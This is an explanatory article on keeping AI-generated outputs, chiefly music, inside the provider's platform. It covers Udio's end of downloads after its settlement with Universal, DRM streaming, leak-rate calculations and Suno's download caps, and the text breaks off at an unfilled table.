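# Keeping AI-generated outputs on controlled platforms to limit harm

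## What it means to keep AI outputs on a controlled platform

Most generative AI services let users download what they make, whether it is a song, a picture, a video, a predicted protein structure or a piece of code. Some don't, or do so only under conditions. On such a service, a user can make a song, play it on the provider's website and perhaps share it with other subscribers, but cannot save it to a disk or upload it elsewhere. This arrangement is usually called a walled garden. A plainer term is confinement, which means letting people generate and use outputs only inside the provider's service and allowing either no copies out or only copies the provider has approved. The best-known example is Udio, a music generator that stopped offering downloads in October 2025, when it settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group, the largest record company. Universal announced that users'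 creations would from then on be "controlled within a walled garden" (Universal Music Group, 2025).

An exit is any route the provider allows outputs to leave by, such as a download button, an export function or a release after review. Leakage occurs when outputs leave by a route the provider did not allow. The difference matters because a provider can count what passes through an exit but mostly has to guess at what leaks.

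Confinement is meant to prevent people from copying an AI output. It can replace or supplement watermarking, in which the provider builds a signal into an output so that a detector can later find it in copies.

### Weights, permission, outputs and records

A provider can keep control of four things that discussions of "closed" AI often confuse: the model's weights, permission to use the model, its outputs, and records of those outputs. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the provider. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers still has to decide who may send requests and which requests to refuse. The records are the stored songs or images, or compact descriptions of them, along with the associated accounts and times.

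Providers keep different combinations of four controls: over the model's weights, who may use the model, records of its use, and where its outputs go. A typical chatbot company keeps the weights, decides who may use the model, and stores records for some period, but it doesn't control where the answers go, because users can copy the text. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about proteins of the COVID-19 virus without giving them any way to run the model. It released the outputs but kept the weights and control over who could use the model. A provider that publishes a model's weights for download gives up all four controls, at least over the copies other people run.

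Confinement concerns a model's outputs, while the better-developed theory concerns access to its weights and permission to use it. In *Structured Access* (2022), the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane gave that name to an arrangement in which users interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of receiving a copy. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building another one, in ways that get around the use controls. These are needed because a safety feature does little good if a user can download the model and train the feature away.

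Shevlane argues for this on the grounds that software is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use without possessing it. Once someone shares information, they cannot take it back, and recipients can easily pass it on. Nor can they share only part of it in a way that permits only good uses. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them full use of the chatbot. A hosted service avoids these problems because the provider can watch how people use the model, block those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

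The reasoning behind structured access to models applies to outputs up to a point. A generated song is information too, and once a user has a copy, the provider can't recall it. But confinement is weaker for outputs than structured access is for models. A provider can run a model entirely on its own hardware without giving users the weights, whereas users must hear, see or read an output for it to be of use to them. Playback always takes place on the user's machine, and Shevlane calls structured access for software on users' own machines "an uphill struggle" because the provider has so little control there.

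Shevlane also responds to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane argues that publishing a model lets people use it but doesn't give them a say over how others use it, and that they would get that say only if a wider body, such as a government, set the terms of access. The objection seems stronger when a developer withholds an output, because a user who writes the prompt, picks the best of twenty versions and reworks the lyrics tends to regard the song as their own work. Most people don't feel that way about a company's model weights.

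### One song, from prompt to playback

Suppose a user asks a hosted music generator for a slow country ballad about a lighthouse. The request goes to the provider's servers, linked to the user's account. A filter there may block it, for instance if it names a singer who has not agreed to be imitated. Otherwise the model generates an audio file, and the service stores it with the account, the prompt and the time.

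At this moment the provider can also compute a fingerprint, a compact description of the audio that a computer can later match against a copy, even an altered one. Udio agreed to do this in April 2025, when it still allowed downloads. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*, the plan was to register each track with Audible Magic as soon as it was generated. Audible Magic identifies recordings for streaming services and distributors, which would then be able to recognise the track when somebody submitted it.

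When the user presses play, the server sends the sound to a browser or an app, which plays it. A download button also lets the user save the file to disk, where it is outside the platform's control. Udio's chief executive, Sanchez, told users in *A New Era of Music* that the company was disabling downloads that day.

How the provider traces the song to the account that made it depends on where the song is now. Inside the service, the provider can look up the account in a database. When a copy is found elsewhere, the provider must first recognise the song as its own, because nothing in an ordinary audio file identifies the account. A fingerprint match or a watermark can restore the link if somebody runs the check and the copy has not changed too much.

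A provider revokes an output, or withdraws it from use, by deleting the stored file or blocking playback. People can then no longer play the song on the platform, including friends who had a link to it. Copies outside the platform remain. The provider can ask a streaming service to take down a copy, and the service may agree, but the provider can't remove a copy from somebody's phone.

Auditing means inspecting what people have made and who made it. A controlled platform also records how often people played a song, who shared it, and which other songs were based on it. Once the song leaves the platform, the provider still knows when it was made and by which account, but not whether it has since become a ringtone, the soundtrack of a scam advertisement, or one of five thousand tracks in a royalty fraud.

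Good records and marks can therefore restore some of the tracing and auditing lost when outputs leave the platform, but none of the ability to revoke them. That ability is the main advantage of confinement over watermarking alone. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) list three limits of logging everything a model generates: it requires storage and coordination between organisations, it exposes people's private dealings with the model, and it is impossible for models that anyone can download and run.

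Regulators in Europe treat marking as the normal tool and give confinement a very small role. In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for companies that have to label AI-generated content under the EU's AI Act. Signatories mark most kinds of output in at least two ways, usually with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes fingerprinting and the logging of each generation as optional additions, and *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, notes that they cannot replace the marks. According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), one mark is enough for a generator inside a physical product with a closed and mainly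 educational environment, if effective technical measures keep the outputs from leaving. A classroom robot might qualify, but a music website presumably would not, even if it blocked downloads. The robot's maker would still have to apply one mark, which is sensible if some outputs are expected to leak.

### Re-recording and the single copy

Anyone who can hear a song can record it, either with a second phone held near the loudspeaker or with software that captures the signal on its way to the speakers. The same is true of a video on a screen or an image in an app. This is called re-recording, or the analog hole. Digital rights management (DRM), the combination of encryption and licensed players that lets a customer play a file without saving it, makes copying less convenient. It cannot prevent re-recording, because the player has to decrypt the music and turn it into sound. The copy may be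 slightly worse than the original, but that rarely matters for a deepfake or a pop song.

The classic argument about what follows from this dates from 2002 and came from four engineers at Microsoft. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied content, from file-sharing networks to discs handed round a dormitory. They started from three assumptions:

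1. Some fraction of users will get hold of any widely distributed object in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy an object if copying it is possible and interesting.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If these hold, every protection system leaks whatever is popular, either because an expert defeats it or because a copy got out before the protection was added. After that, protecting other copies hardly matters, because people can get the unprotected version from each other. *DarkNet* (2002), on the security blog Freedom to Tinker, concluded that copy prevention would have to be perfect to work at all. Biddle and colleagues observed that, even then, a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to copy and share programmes from subscription television.

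This argument applies only partly to AI outputs. Biddle and colleagues were writing about mass-market goods that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and they explicitly set aside military, industrial and personal secrets. Most generated songs have an audience of one or two, and nobody will bother to copy them, so the second assumption fails for most of what a generator produces. On the other hand, the listener is also the person who made the song, quite possibly in order to publish it. Unlike a record company's customer, who had to be tempted into copying, the user of a confined generator may have wanted a copy from the start.

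Biddle and colleagues also concede that if people shared only within small, isolated groups, even weak DRM would be highly effective. This supports confining outputs to a group such as a few hundred vetted researchers, who could lose their jobs for leaking and don't share files with large numbers of strangers. It offers little support for relying on confinement in a service with millions of subscribers.

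### How many outputs get out

A calculation shows why a platform that lets some outputs escape can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a service generates n outputs, and each escapes with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that all n stay inside is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected number of escapes is np.

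| Chance that each output escapes (p) | Outputs (n) | Expected escapes (np) | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

In the third row, about 10 of 10,000 outputs get out. That is a large success against volume harm, which grows with the number of outputs that get out. Examples include spam and royalty fraud, in which someone uploads thousands of generated tracks and has bots play them. A fraudster who can extract only ten tracks instead of ten thousand can't make a living from the scheme. Single-copy harm is harm that one escaped output can do in full, such as an intimate fake image of a real person or a working method for breaking into a computer system. Against this kind of harm, the third row is a near-certain failure, because at least one output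 will almost certainly get out. To bring the chance of any escape down to about 1%, the provider would have to make each output a thousand times less likely to leak, as in the last row. The number of outputs, n, also rises every day the service runs, so a leak probability, p, that looks adequate at launch will not stay adequate.

np counts different outputs rather than copies, so a song that escapes and reaches a million listeners counts only once. This matters little for royalty fraud, which depends on spreading plays over many tracks, but it means a low count is little reassurance to a provider worried about a fake speech by a politician.

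The independence assumption is the weak part, because escapes have common causes. Biddle and colleagues described most commercial DRM as open to "break-once, break everywhere" attacks, in which a method that defeats one player works on all of them. DVD encryption was broken this way. The code for defeating it spread over websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although American law in principle made developing such code a crime. The equivalent for a confined generator would be a browser extension that saves whatever the service plays.

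This kind of correlation changes the odds of an escape without changing the expected number. Suppose outputs can leak only through a tool that releases all 10,000 at once, and there is a 0.1% chance that somebody publishes one. The expected number of escapes is still 10, but the chance of at least one escape is now only 0.1%, and if one output escapes, they all do. A provider who relies on the formula for independent leaks may therefore overestimate the risk of a first escape and badly underestimate the worst case. Real services probably face both a steady trickle of leaks from people holding phones to loudspeakers and some chance of a tool that releases everything.

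The formula also uses the same p for every output, which seems to me the more serious error, because users choose what to extract. The chance that someone re-records an idle lighthouse ballad is close to zero, while the chance that someone captures a fake nude of a classmate, made to be sent round, is close to one. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 outputs are of the second kind and each escapes with probability 0.9, while the other 9,990 each escape with probability 0.0001. The expected total is again almost exactly 10, but on average nine of those are the outputs the provider most wanted to keep in. A provider who measured only the overall leak rate could not detect this.

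## Udio: a music generator that stopped allowing downloads

Udio let users download their songs for a year and a half, then stopped. The change gives some evidence of the drawbacks of confining outputs to a platform and of how a company tries to enforce it. Former Google DeepMind researchers built the service and opened a public test version on 10 April 2024. A user typed a description, such as a genre and a theme for the lyrics, and got two pieces of music within seconds. The service was free at first, with a limit of 600 files a month. In May the company added subscriptions, from $10 a month for 1,200 thirty-second clips to $30 for 4,800, according to Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), its formal reply to a lawsuit by Sony Music. Users could download songs as MP3s, and paying users could also download higher-quality WAV files. Udio also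 offered stems, the separate tracks for voice, drums and other parts, for people who wanted to finish a song in other software.

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Udio and its rival Suno for copyright infringement. Udio was already a large source of new music. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on 'walled gardens' in AI music* puts its early output at ten songs a second, or about 864,000 a day. The labels alleged that Udio had copied their recordings to train its model, and cited outputs that resembled existing songs as evidence. The Independent's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* describes one of these outputs, a song generated from the prompt "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop". Its melody was very like that of "My Girl", which the Temptations recorded in 1964.

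Universal settled its dispute with Udio over the model's training data on 29 October 2025, for an undisclosed sum. Universal licensed its recordings and songs to Udio, and the two companies promised a new subscription service in 2026, with a model trained on licensed music. Udio immediately ended downloads of audio, video and stems. The restriction keeps Udio's songs from competing with Universal's on streaming services, though it does nothing about past training.

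Udio gave subscribers some compensation for the loss of downloads by letting them make more songs. The help page *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership* lists a one-time gift of 1,000 credits and an increase in the standard plan's monthly limit from 1,200 credits to 2,400.

After an outcry, Udio opened a 48-hour window on 3 November in which users could download their existing songs, as VCPost reported in *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025). According to AI Musicpreneur, a site for people who make music with AI, songs saved in the window stayed under the old terms, which gave users ownership and commercial rights. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said the company had "worked with partners" to arrange the window, so Universal had presumably agreed to it. Two days was not long for a heavy user. Someone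 who had used the full allowance of the $10 plan for a year would have had 14,400 clips, and saving them all one at a time would have meant downloading five a minute for the full 48 hours.

Other rights holders followed Universal. Warner settled and signed a licence in November 2025. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, did the same in January 2026, as did the music publisher Kobalt and the distributor Believe in April. *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) adds the National Music Publishers' Association to the list. Sony is the only major label still suing. It filed a second case in July 2026, alleging that Udio had copied 30,117 of its recordings.

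### The licensed service

The new service will be called Starstruck. The companies had promised it for 2026, but it does not seem to have launched by early December. Everything known about how confinement works at Udio therefore comes from the older product with its download button removed, and Starstruck's terms are known mainly from a leak. Hu's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* described a recording of a private webinar that Udio and Kobalt held on 30 April 2026, at which Sanchez demonstrated the app.

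Starstruck is a phone app for fans. Users will always have to choose a particular song and an artist who has agreed to take part. They can have one artist cover another's song, keep the lyrics and replace the music, or move a recording into a different style. They can also write their own lyrics for a chosen artist's voice, within limits on topic and language. Rights holders earn a royalty each time a user presses "create". There will be two subscription tiers, each with a monthly cap on creations. Users can't export a song or distribute it elsewhere.

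Ownership also changes. When a Kobalt member asked who would own the recordings, Sanchez answered that they would belong to whoever holds the chosen artist's rights, usually a label. The fan pays to create and listen to them. This avoids a problem with the older service, where people who had been told they owned their songs suddenly lost access to them. It also gives Udio and the labels a simpler legal claim against anyone who posts a Starstruck song on another site, since that person would have no rights in the recording.

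### Removing the button, then encrypting the stream

Udio first removed the export function, but this did not make the audio itself harder to copy. Unless the provider protects the stream, software on the user's computer can save the audio.

Udio and Universal also promised to use filtering and fingerprinting while they built the new service. Udio's paying subscribers can upload a recording as a starting point, so a filter can compare the upload with fingerprints of known songs and reject a song that the user has no right to rework. A similar check on the output can catch a generated song that is too close to an existing one.

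How well Udio's filters work is in dispute. Zachary Bishop, an electronic musician from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued the company on 4 December 2026. In August 2025 Bishop had typed "Song in the style of Zanther" and, according to the complaint, received a track with about 30 seconds that closely reproduced the chorus of one of his songs. He tried again on 15 June 2026, months after Udio had stopped allowing downloads, with prompts that named three other songs. Boles reports that the complaint alleges one result had a lead synthesiser line substantially similar to the original. No court has yet tested these claims. If Bishop is right, the filters failed to block imitations of an independent artist whom none of the licences covered. Confinement would at least have kept the later imitation on Udio's site, which is some help to a musician worried about competition on Spotify but doesn't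 help one who objects to the imitation itself.

The strongest measure came in July 2026, when BuyDRM, a company that sells copy protection, announced that Udio was using its service. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) names the three systems it supports: Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. Udio needs several because no single one works on every browser and device. They all follow roughly the same steps:

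1. The provider encrypts the audio with a secret key before anyone plays it. Without that key, the file is noise.
2. When the user presses play, the browser or app fetches the encrypted audio along with a label that identifies the key it needs.
3. A sealed component inside the browser or operating system writes a request for a licence. The request includes proof that the component is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.
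4. A licence server checks the request and whether this user may play this song. It then sends back the key, wrapped in a second layer of encryption that only that component can open, together with rules such as an expiry time.
5. The component unwraps the key, decrypts the audio a little at a time and passes it on for playback. Neither the web page nor the user ever sees the key.

The song and its key are therefore sent separately, and only a player that enforces the rules can combine them. Someone who intercepts the stream or finds the stored pieces on a laptop gets a locked file they can't play. So does someone using a simple browser extension that finds an audio file's address and saves what is there. The provider can also refuse to issue further keys for a song it has withdrawn, so any locked copies stay locked.

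The protection is stronger on devices that decrypt in dedicated hardware than on those that use ordinary software, which a skilled attacker can study more easily. DRM doesn't make re-recording any harder on either kind of device, because the music is always played as sound in the end. Sanchez told Kobalt's members that the encryption planned for Starstruck was a way to make copying harder, which is a fair description of what it can do.

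Udio therefore also plans to identify copies that get out anyway, by putting an inaudible watermark in every output and having distributors and streaming services run fingerprint checks, much like those in its 2025 plan with Audible Magic. Hu points out that the checks depend on the rest of the music business agreeing to run them. They may matter more than the encryption for royalty fraud, because a fraudster has to go through a distributor to get paid. They don't cover songs sent to friends in a group chat.

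### What has got out

The largest group of songs outside Udio's control is those that users downloaded while the company allowed it. If Udio had kept generating ten songs a second from its launch until the end of October 2025, it would have made about 490 million. This estimate is crude because the rate comes from the service's first weeks, and nobody outside the company knows how it changed afterwards. The number of songs people saved isn't public either. But if they saved even one in a hundred, they had several million files on their own disks before Udio stopped allowing downloads, and the 48-hour window added more. Udio can't recall any of these files, and under the terms at the time, their owners may publish and sell them.

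The "My Girl" imitation shows how songs that stayed on Udio's site differed from those that left it. The Independent noticed that, by the time of the settlement, the song's link on the site led to a page reading "Track not found". Udio or the user who made the song may have removed it, but in either case one deletion was enough to end playback on the site.

There seems to be no public figure for how many songs have leaked since. Extension stores show how many people have installed browser extensions that offer to save Udio's songs, but a small count would be weak evidence of little leakage. One user with a working tool can save thousands of songs, and the count misses people who use a general audio recorder or a second phone. It also doesn't distinguish people who use a tool daily from those who tried it once and found that it no longer worked. Searching streaming services for fingerprints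 of songs that Udio generated after 29 October 2025 would be more informative, since none of those songs should be there. Only Udio and its partners can do this search.

The AI music companies' own conduct is better evidence of whether a service can stream music without people copying it. YouTube lets visitors play music without giving them an audio file. On 1 September 2026, Suno admitted in a court filing that it had used YT-DLP, a free program that saves online video and sound, to obtain training audio from YouTube. Udio had made the same admission in April. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* adds that Suno built its model from "tens of millions" of recordings from publicly available sources, though the company did not specify how many came from YouTube. Both companies say their copying was fair use.

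Two start-ups took music from YouTube, which is run by one of the world's richest technology companies, using a tool that anyone can get. This leakage was correlated, because a single working method gave access to a whole catalogue. Udio's service may leak far less, since YouTube holds recordings that millions of people want, whereas most Udio songs interest only the person who made them. Udio's streams may also now be better protected than the ones the two companies copied. But the admissions show that withholding a download button won't stop an organised copier with a reason to want everything. Suno seems to have applied this lesson to its own service, where it rations downloads, and since August 2026 its terms have forbidden users to obtain songs by "recording or stream ripping".

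The lawsuits could also affect how much the law protects a confined service. American law forbids people to break technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and Sony accuses Udio of breaking YouTube's. In October 2025, the month it ended its own downloads, Udio asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the law does not prohibit downloading publicly available videos. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training* explains that Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused in April 2026 but left open whether YouTube's measures really are access controls. A narrow reading of the law would help Udio's defence, but it would also make the law less of a deterrent to people who want to rip songs from Udio. Encryption with licence keys looks much more like an access control than a missing download button does, so the DRM may be worth having for legal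 reasons even where a determined user can get round it.

Sony's first case has also shown that outsiders can obtain a provider's records. On 1 December 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its logs, which contain users' prompts and the tracks the model made in response, by 18 December. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that the two sides had hired a neutral statistician to help them draw a representative sample, and that the order leaves open whether the sample will include account details. The order lets an opponent with a strong motive to look closely audit Udio without its consent. Such an audit does not depend on confinement, because a service that allows downloads can keep the same logs. Users who thought their prompts were private may not welcome it.

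### What confinement cost Udio and its users

The change immediately hurt people who had planned to use their songs outside Udio. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that the new rules barred them from putting tracks on streaming services or using them in personal content. On Reddit, users wrote that they felt betrayed, and many vowed to cancel. An Associated Press report carried by The Independent described an "apparent exodus" of paying users. The evidence was mostly forum posts, which over-represent angry users, and Udio does not appear to have published any cancellation figures.

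Revenue data are hardly better. AppGoblin's *Udio*, a page of third-party estimates for the company's iPhone app, lists about 11,700 monthly users and less than $10,000 in monthly revenue in early 2026. These estimates leave out everyone who subscribes through the website, so the low revenue figure doesn't show that the venture-backed company is doing badly. There is also no matching estimate from before the ban.

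Hu found that in May 2026 the most popular songs on Udio were getting about 100 plays a month, while the top songs on Suno regularly passed 200,000 on Suno's own site. Hu blames Udio's policy of keeping songs on its platform. Fans remix a song to send it to someone, post it and argue about it, and a service that forbids this takes away much of the reason to make a remix.

The argument is plausible, but the download ban can't explain the whole gap of two thousand to one. Suno may well have had a far bigger audience before the ban, and Udio was neglecting its website while it built Starstruck. Separating these causes would require Udio's play counts for September and December 2025, which are not public. The comparison does suggest that the remaining service has very little community activity. People may still be making songs there for themselves, but play counts for the top tracks would not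 show this.

Udio's low use makes it harder to claim that blocking downloads prevented harm. If few songs leave Udio because few people still make songs there, the block has worked mainly by shrinking the service. The people who left may have kept generating music elsewhere. Anyone who wanted a file to upload could get one from another generator, and those most determined to upload in bulk had the most reason to switch.

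### Sanchez's defence

Andrew Sanchez defended the policy in an interview at an industry breakfast in London on 19 May 2026. Music Business Worldwide published the interview. He said that being in favour of a walled garden "isn't something I'm apologizing for". His main argument is that a service that keeps songs on its platform can offer features that artists would not otherwise agree to, including a named singer's voice. He says that more than 90% of Udio's users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song, and that few artists will license this unless they control where the results go.

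This argument is better than the one about preventing abuse. The interviewer, Tim Ingham, asked about somebody who makes a thousand generic pop songs to siphon $2,000 a month out of Spotify's royalties. Sanchez replied that users of the new platform won't be able to take a song off it and use it for something else. That is a good answer for Udio, since a fraudster who had to re-record a thousand songs in real time and get them past fingerprint checks would probably turn to an easier method. It doesn't show that Spotify loses less money overall, because the fraudster may switch to another generator.

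Ingham also asked why control should work now when DRM on CDs had failed. Sanchez admitted he didn't remember that era and called Udio's measures a "best effort". He would rely on takedowns for copies that leak. He also wants Congress to create a federal right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness, which now varies by state. Relying on the law after a leak is reasonable for royalties, because if a streaming service removes an imitation after a week, the artist has lost only a week's income from it. But it would do little for a singer whose cloned voice appeared in a song that everybody heard during that week.

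Sanchez does not regard the present arrangement as permanent either. He said there might be ways to get something off the platform "two years, five years down the line", if all the parties were comfortable with it. He imagined a limited amount of high-quality music leaving the platform, under tight control, for DJs and producers to use. He named no technical milestone, such as a watermark that survives re-recording or a measured rate of leakage, that would allow this. Users who want their songs back must therefore wait for the companies that asked for confinement to change their minds.

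### Universal's other licensed products

Universal has argued publicly with Suno over downloads, but there is only limited evidence that it demands confinement from everyone it licenses. On 21 May 2026 Universal and Spotify announced that Premium subscribers would be able to pay extra to make AI covers and remixes of Universal's songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Hu, writing the same week, expected Spotify's version to be closed too. This is likely, since Spotify's ordinary music stays inside its app, but the product had not yet shipped when Hu made the forecast.

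Even less is clear about ElevenLabs, a company best known for synthetic voices. *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* (Tate, 2026) reported in September that the companies' planned platform will use licensed music from artists who want to participate. Artists' consent determines which recordings a service can use, but the service could still allow downloads. The public evidence about KLAY Vision, another music start-up, shows only that it has a business relationship with Universal, which listed it among its AI partners when announcing the Udio deal. Universal is also working with Stability AI on tools for professional musicians. Those tools would be of little use if producers couldn't take the results into a studio, so Universal may be willing to let professionals take outputs off the platform while refusing to let fans do so.

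Spotify would be the most informative test of keeping generated songs on a platform at scale. It has more than 290 million paying subscribers, and a fan who makes a remix there could share it with friends who already use the app. That would give fans much of what Udio's users lost when downloads ended. But a service that size would also generate far more songs, many of them in famous voices, and far more listeners could use a phone to record them from a loudspeaker.

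## Suno: rationed downloads and the argument for open distribution

Suno, Udio's larger rival, lets users download songs but limits how many. More than 100 million people have used its music generator and over 2 million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. Warner settled its lawsuit against Suno in November 2025 and granted it a licence. Universal and Sony are still suing. In September 2026 they filed a second case over another 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). One of Universal's main objections is that Suno lets users download songs.

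### Two views of the download button

Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026) covers a January 2026 podcast in which Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, argued for keeping AI-generated songs inside the services that make them. Nash sees a licensed AI service as a place for fans to play with an artist's recordings. If fans can also post the results on Spotify or Apple Music, in his view, they are using the artist's work and name to compete with the artist. Artists must opt in to these services, and Nash doubted that many would on those terms. Asked whether this was why Universal had no deal with Suno, he mentioned the lawsuit and then more or less said yes. He added that the AI music services Universal supports plan to keep songs inside. Universal therefore seems close to requiring confinement for a licence, although it may make exceptions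 for professional tools.

Universal also worries that generated tracks will dilute artists' royalties. Streaming services usually pay artists from a common pool, divided according to plays, so every play of a generated track takes a little money from everybody else, even if the track doesn't sound like any particular artist. Universal withdrew its music from TikTok for about three months in 2024. Nash says a central reason was TikTok's proposal to pay for AI-generated content on the same basis as artists' music.

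Imitations and dilution call for different remedies. A service could deal with imitations by confining to its platform only the songs that use a real artist's voice or recordings. Dilution depends on how many tracks leave the service and how often people or bots play them, so a bland piano piece contributes as much to it as a fake Taylor Swift single. To prevent imitation, Suno says it doesn't allow requests for particular artists. Its chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that the service replaces an artist's name in a prompt with a description of the music. This won't satisfy Universal, whose lawsuit alleges that Suno learned what the music sounds like from recordings it had no permission to use.

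Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, who spent nearly two decades at Warner, made the company's case in a memo titled "Open studios, not walled gardens", posted on 2 February 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over 'walled gardens'* (2026), he argued that if the industry had locked music into closed systems for the past 25 years, there would be no streaming as people know it, no billions of people legally using music on video and social platforms, and no producers making hits in their bedrooms.

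The bedroom producers are a much better example than streaming, which is a poor one because Spotify's subscribers can't save a song as an ordinary file and use it elsewhere. A musician who works at home needs a file to mix, send to a collaborator and eventually release. Axios describes how the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with human producers. A generator that kept the demo on its own website would be of little use to him.

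Nash has said Suno's approach risks "direct cannibalisation" of artists. Figures from Deezer, a French streaming service with its own detector for AI music, suggest that this is happening on a small scale so far. *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, by Deezer's Wendel (2026), reports that fully AI-generated tracks account for 1–3% of the service's streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, though, so the share may be higher on services that don't.

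A second Deezer figure is more favourable to Nash. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of about 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a large library is not much competition. But 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had no AI tracks, so AI songs are reaching ordinary listeners who didn't go looking for them.

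### Why Warner allowed downloads

Warner has licensed both kinds of service. It signed a deal with Suno that let downloads continue in the same month that it settled with Udio. Under the Suno deal, artists choose whether users may generate music with their voices, names, likenesses and compositions, according to the law firm CMS's *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025). Suno agreed to limit downloads to paid accounts, with a monthly cap and the option to buy more.

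Most of the other terms are secret. Universal and Sony asked to see the agreement in their lawsuit, but a magistrate judge refused, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. The labels objected to that ruling in April 2026.

The best-known explanation for Warner's choice is an inference by Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, who suggested that Warner feared losing AI music to unregulated foreign competitors. Suno users had the same thought, and one wrote on Reddit after the deal, "Soon there will be a model from China to fill the gap."

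If a ban on downloads drives users to a substitute, such as a foreign service or an open-weight model that they run themselves, the labels earn nothing from it. The substitute also might not filter imitations or keep records that an American court can obtain. Just as many songs could then reach Spotify, but the labels would have lost the income and oversight. An open-weight model would be the worst outcome for Warner, because no company could later impose a cap on it.

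This argument is stronger against a total ban on downloads than against a generous cap, since someone who wants three songs a month has no reason to leave Suno if the cap is generous. But the heaviest exporters have a reason to leave, and they contribute most to dilution. A cap could therefore keep most of Suno's customers while sending those exporters to a service that Warner has no influence over.

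Money may explain as much as fear of China does. Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026, and Axios reports that its agreements give rights holders a share, which would be worth less if users left. Warner may also have seen the angry reaction to Udio's ban a few weeks earlier and wanted to avoid the same reaction at Suno, the bigger company.

### The rules since 3 September 2026

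In August 2026 Shulman distinguished songs people make for themselves, such as a lullaby for a child, from the "mass export" of content to streaming services. He said the coming download limits would make large-scale abuse much harder without affecting the vast majority of users. Four days later Suno published the specific limits in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Until then, paying subscribers could download as much as they liked.

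Since 3 September, Pro subscribers have been able to download 20 songs a month, and subscribers to the more expensive Premier plan 60. Free users get seven in total, for personal use only, although Warner's announcement had said they would get none. Anyone who reaches the limit can buy more, though Suno didn't give a price in its August announcement. Premier subscribers can also export without limit from Suno Studio, a production suite for making and editing the separate parts of a song.

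Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* states that a song uses one download, stems included, no matter how many times or in what formats a user saves it. Unused downloads expire at the end of the month. The limits also cover songs made before September, so a subscriber with a library of several thousand can still play them all on Suno but can download only a few. The FAQ refers people who had paid a year in advance for unlimited downloads to the instructions for cancelling.

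A paying user who downloads a song may sell it, unless it is a remix of another user's song. Suno allows these remixes if the original maker agrees, and they are for non-commercial use even after a permitted download. This rule addresses some of Nash's concern about derivatives, but Suno relies on users to obey it once the file has left the platform.

Suno can suspend users who break its ban on recording and stream ripping, or report them to the police. It hasn't explained how it would catch them, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* points out. An account that plays 500 songs in a row might look suspicious, but recording songs with a phone next to a loudspeaker leaves no trace on Suno's servers.

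Suno may be able to do more once a song reaches a distributor, a company that delivers music to streaming services. The terms allow Suno to add a watermark, fingerprint or metadata showing the user's subscription tier and whether the song was a permitted download. If the mark survives recording and distributors check for it, they could reject a ripped song even if Suno never detected the ripping. Shulman promised new watermarks and fingerprints within weeks, shortly before an EU deadline for marking AI-generated content.

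### What a cap can limit

*Suno Download Limits*, a page by the rival music generator Mubert, says Suno describes the Pro plan's 2,500 monthly credits as enough for up to 500 songs, or about five credits per song. The same rate gives the approximate number of songs for the other plans.

| Plan | Price per month | Songs it can make per month | Downloads allowed | Share that may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
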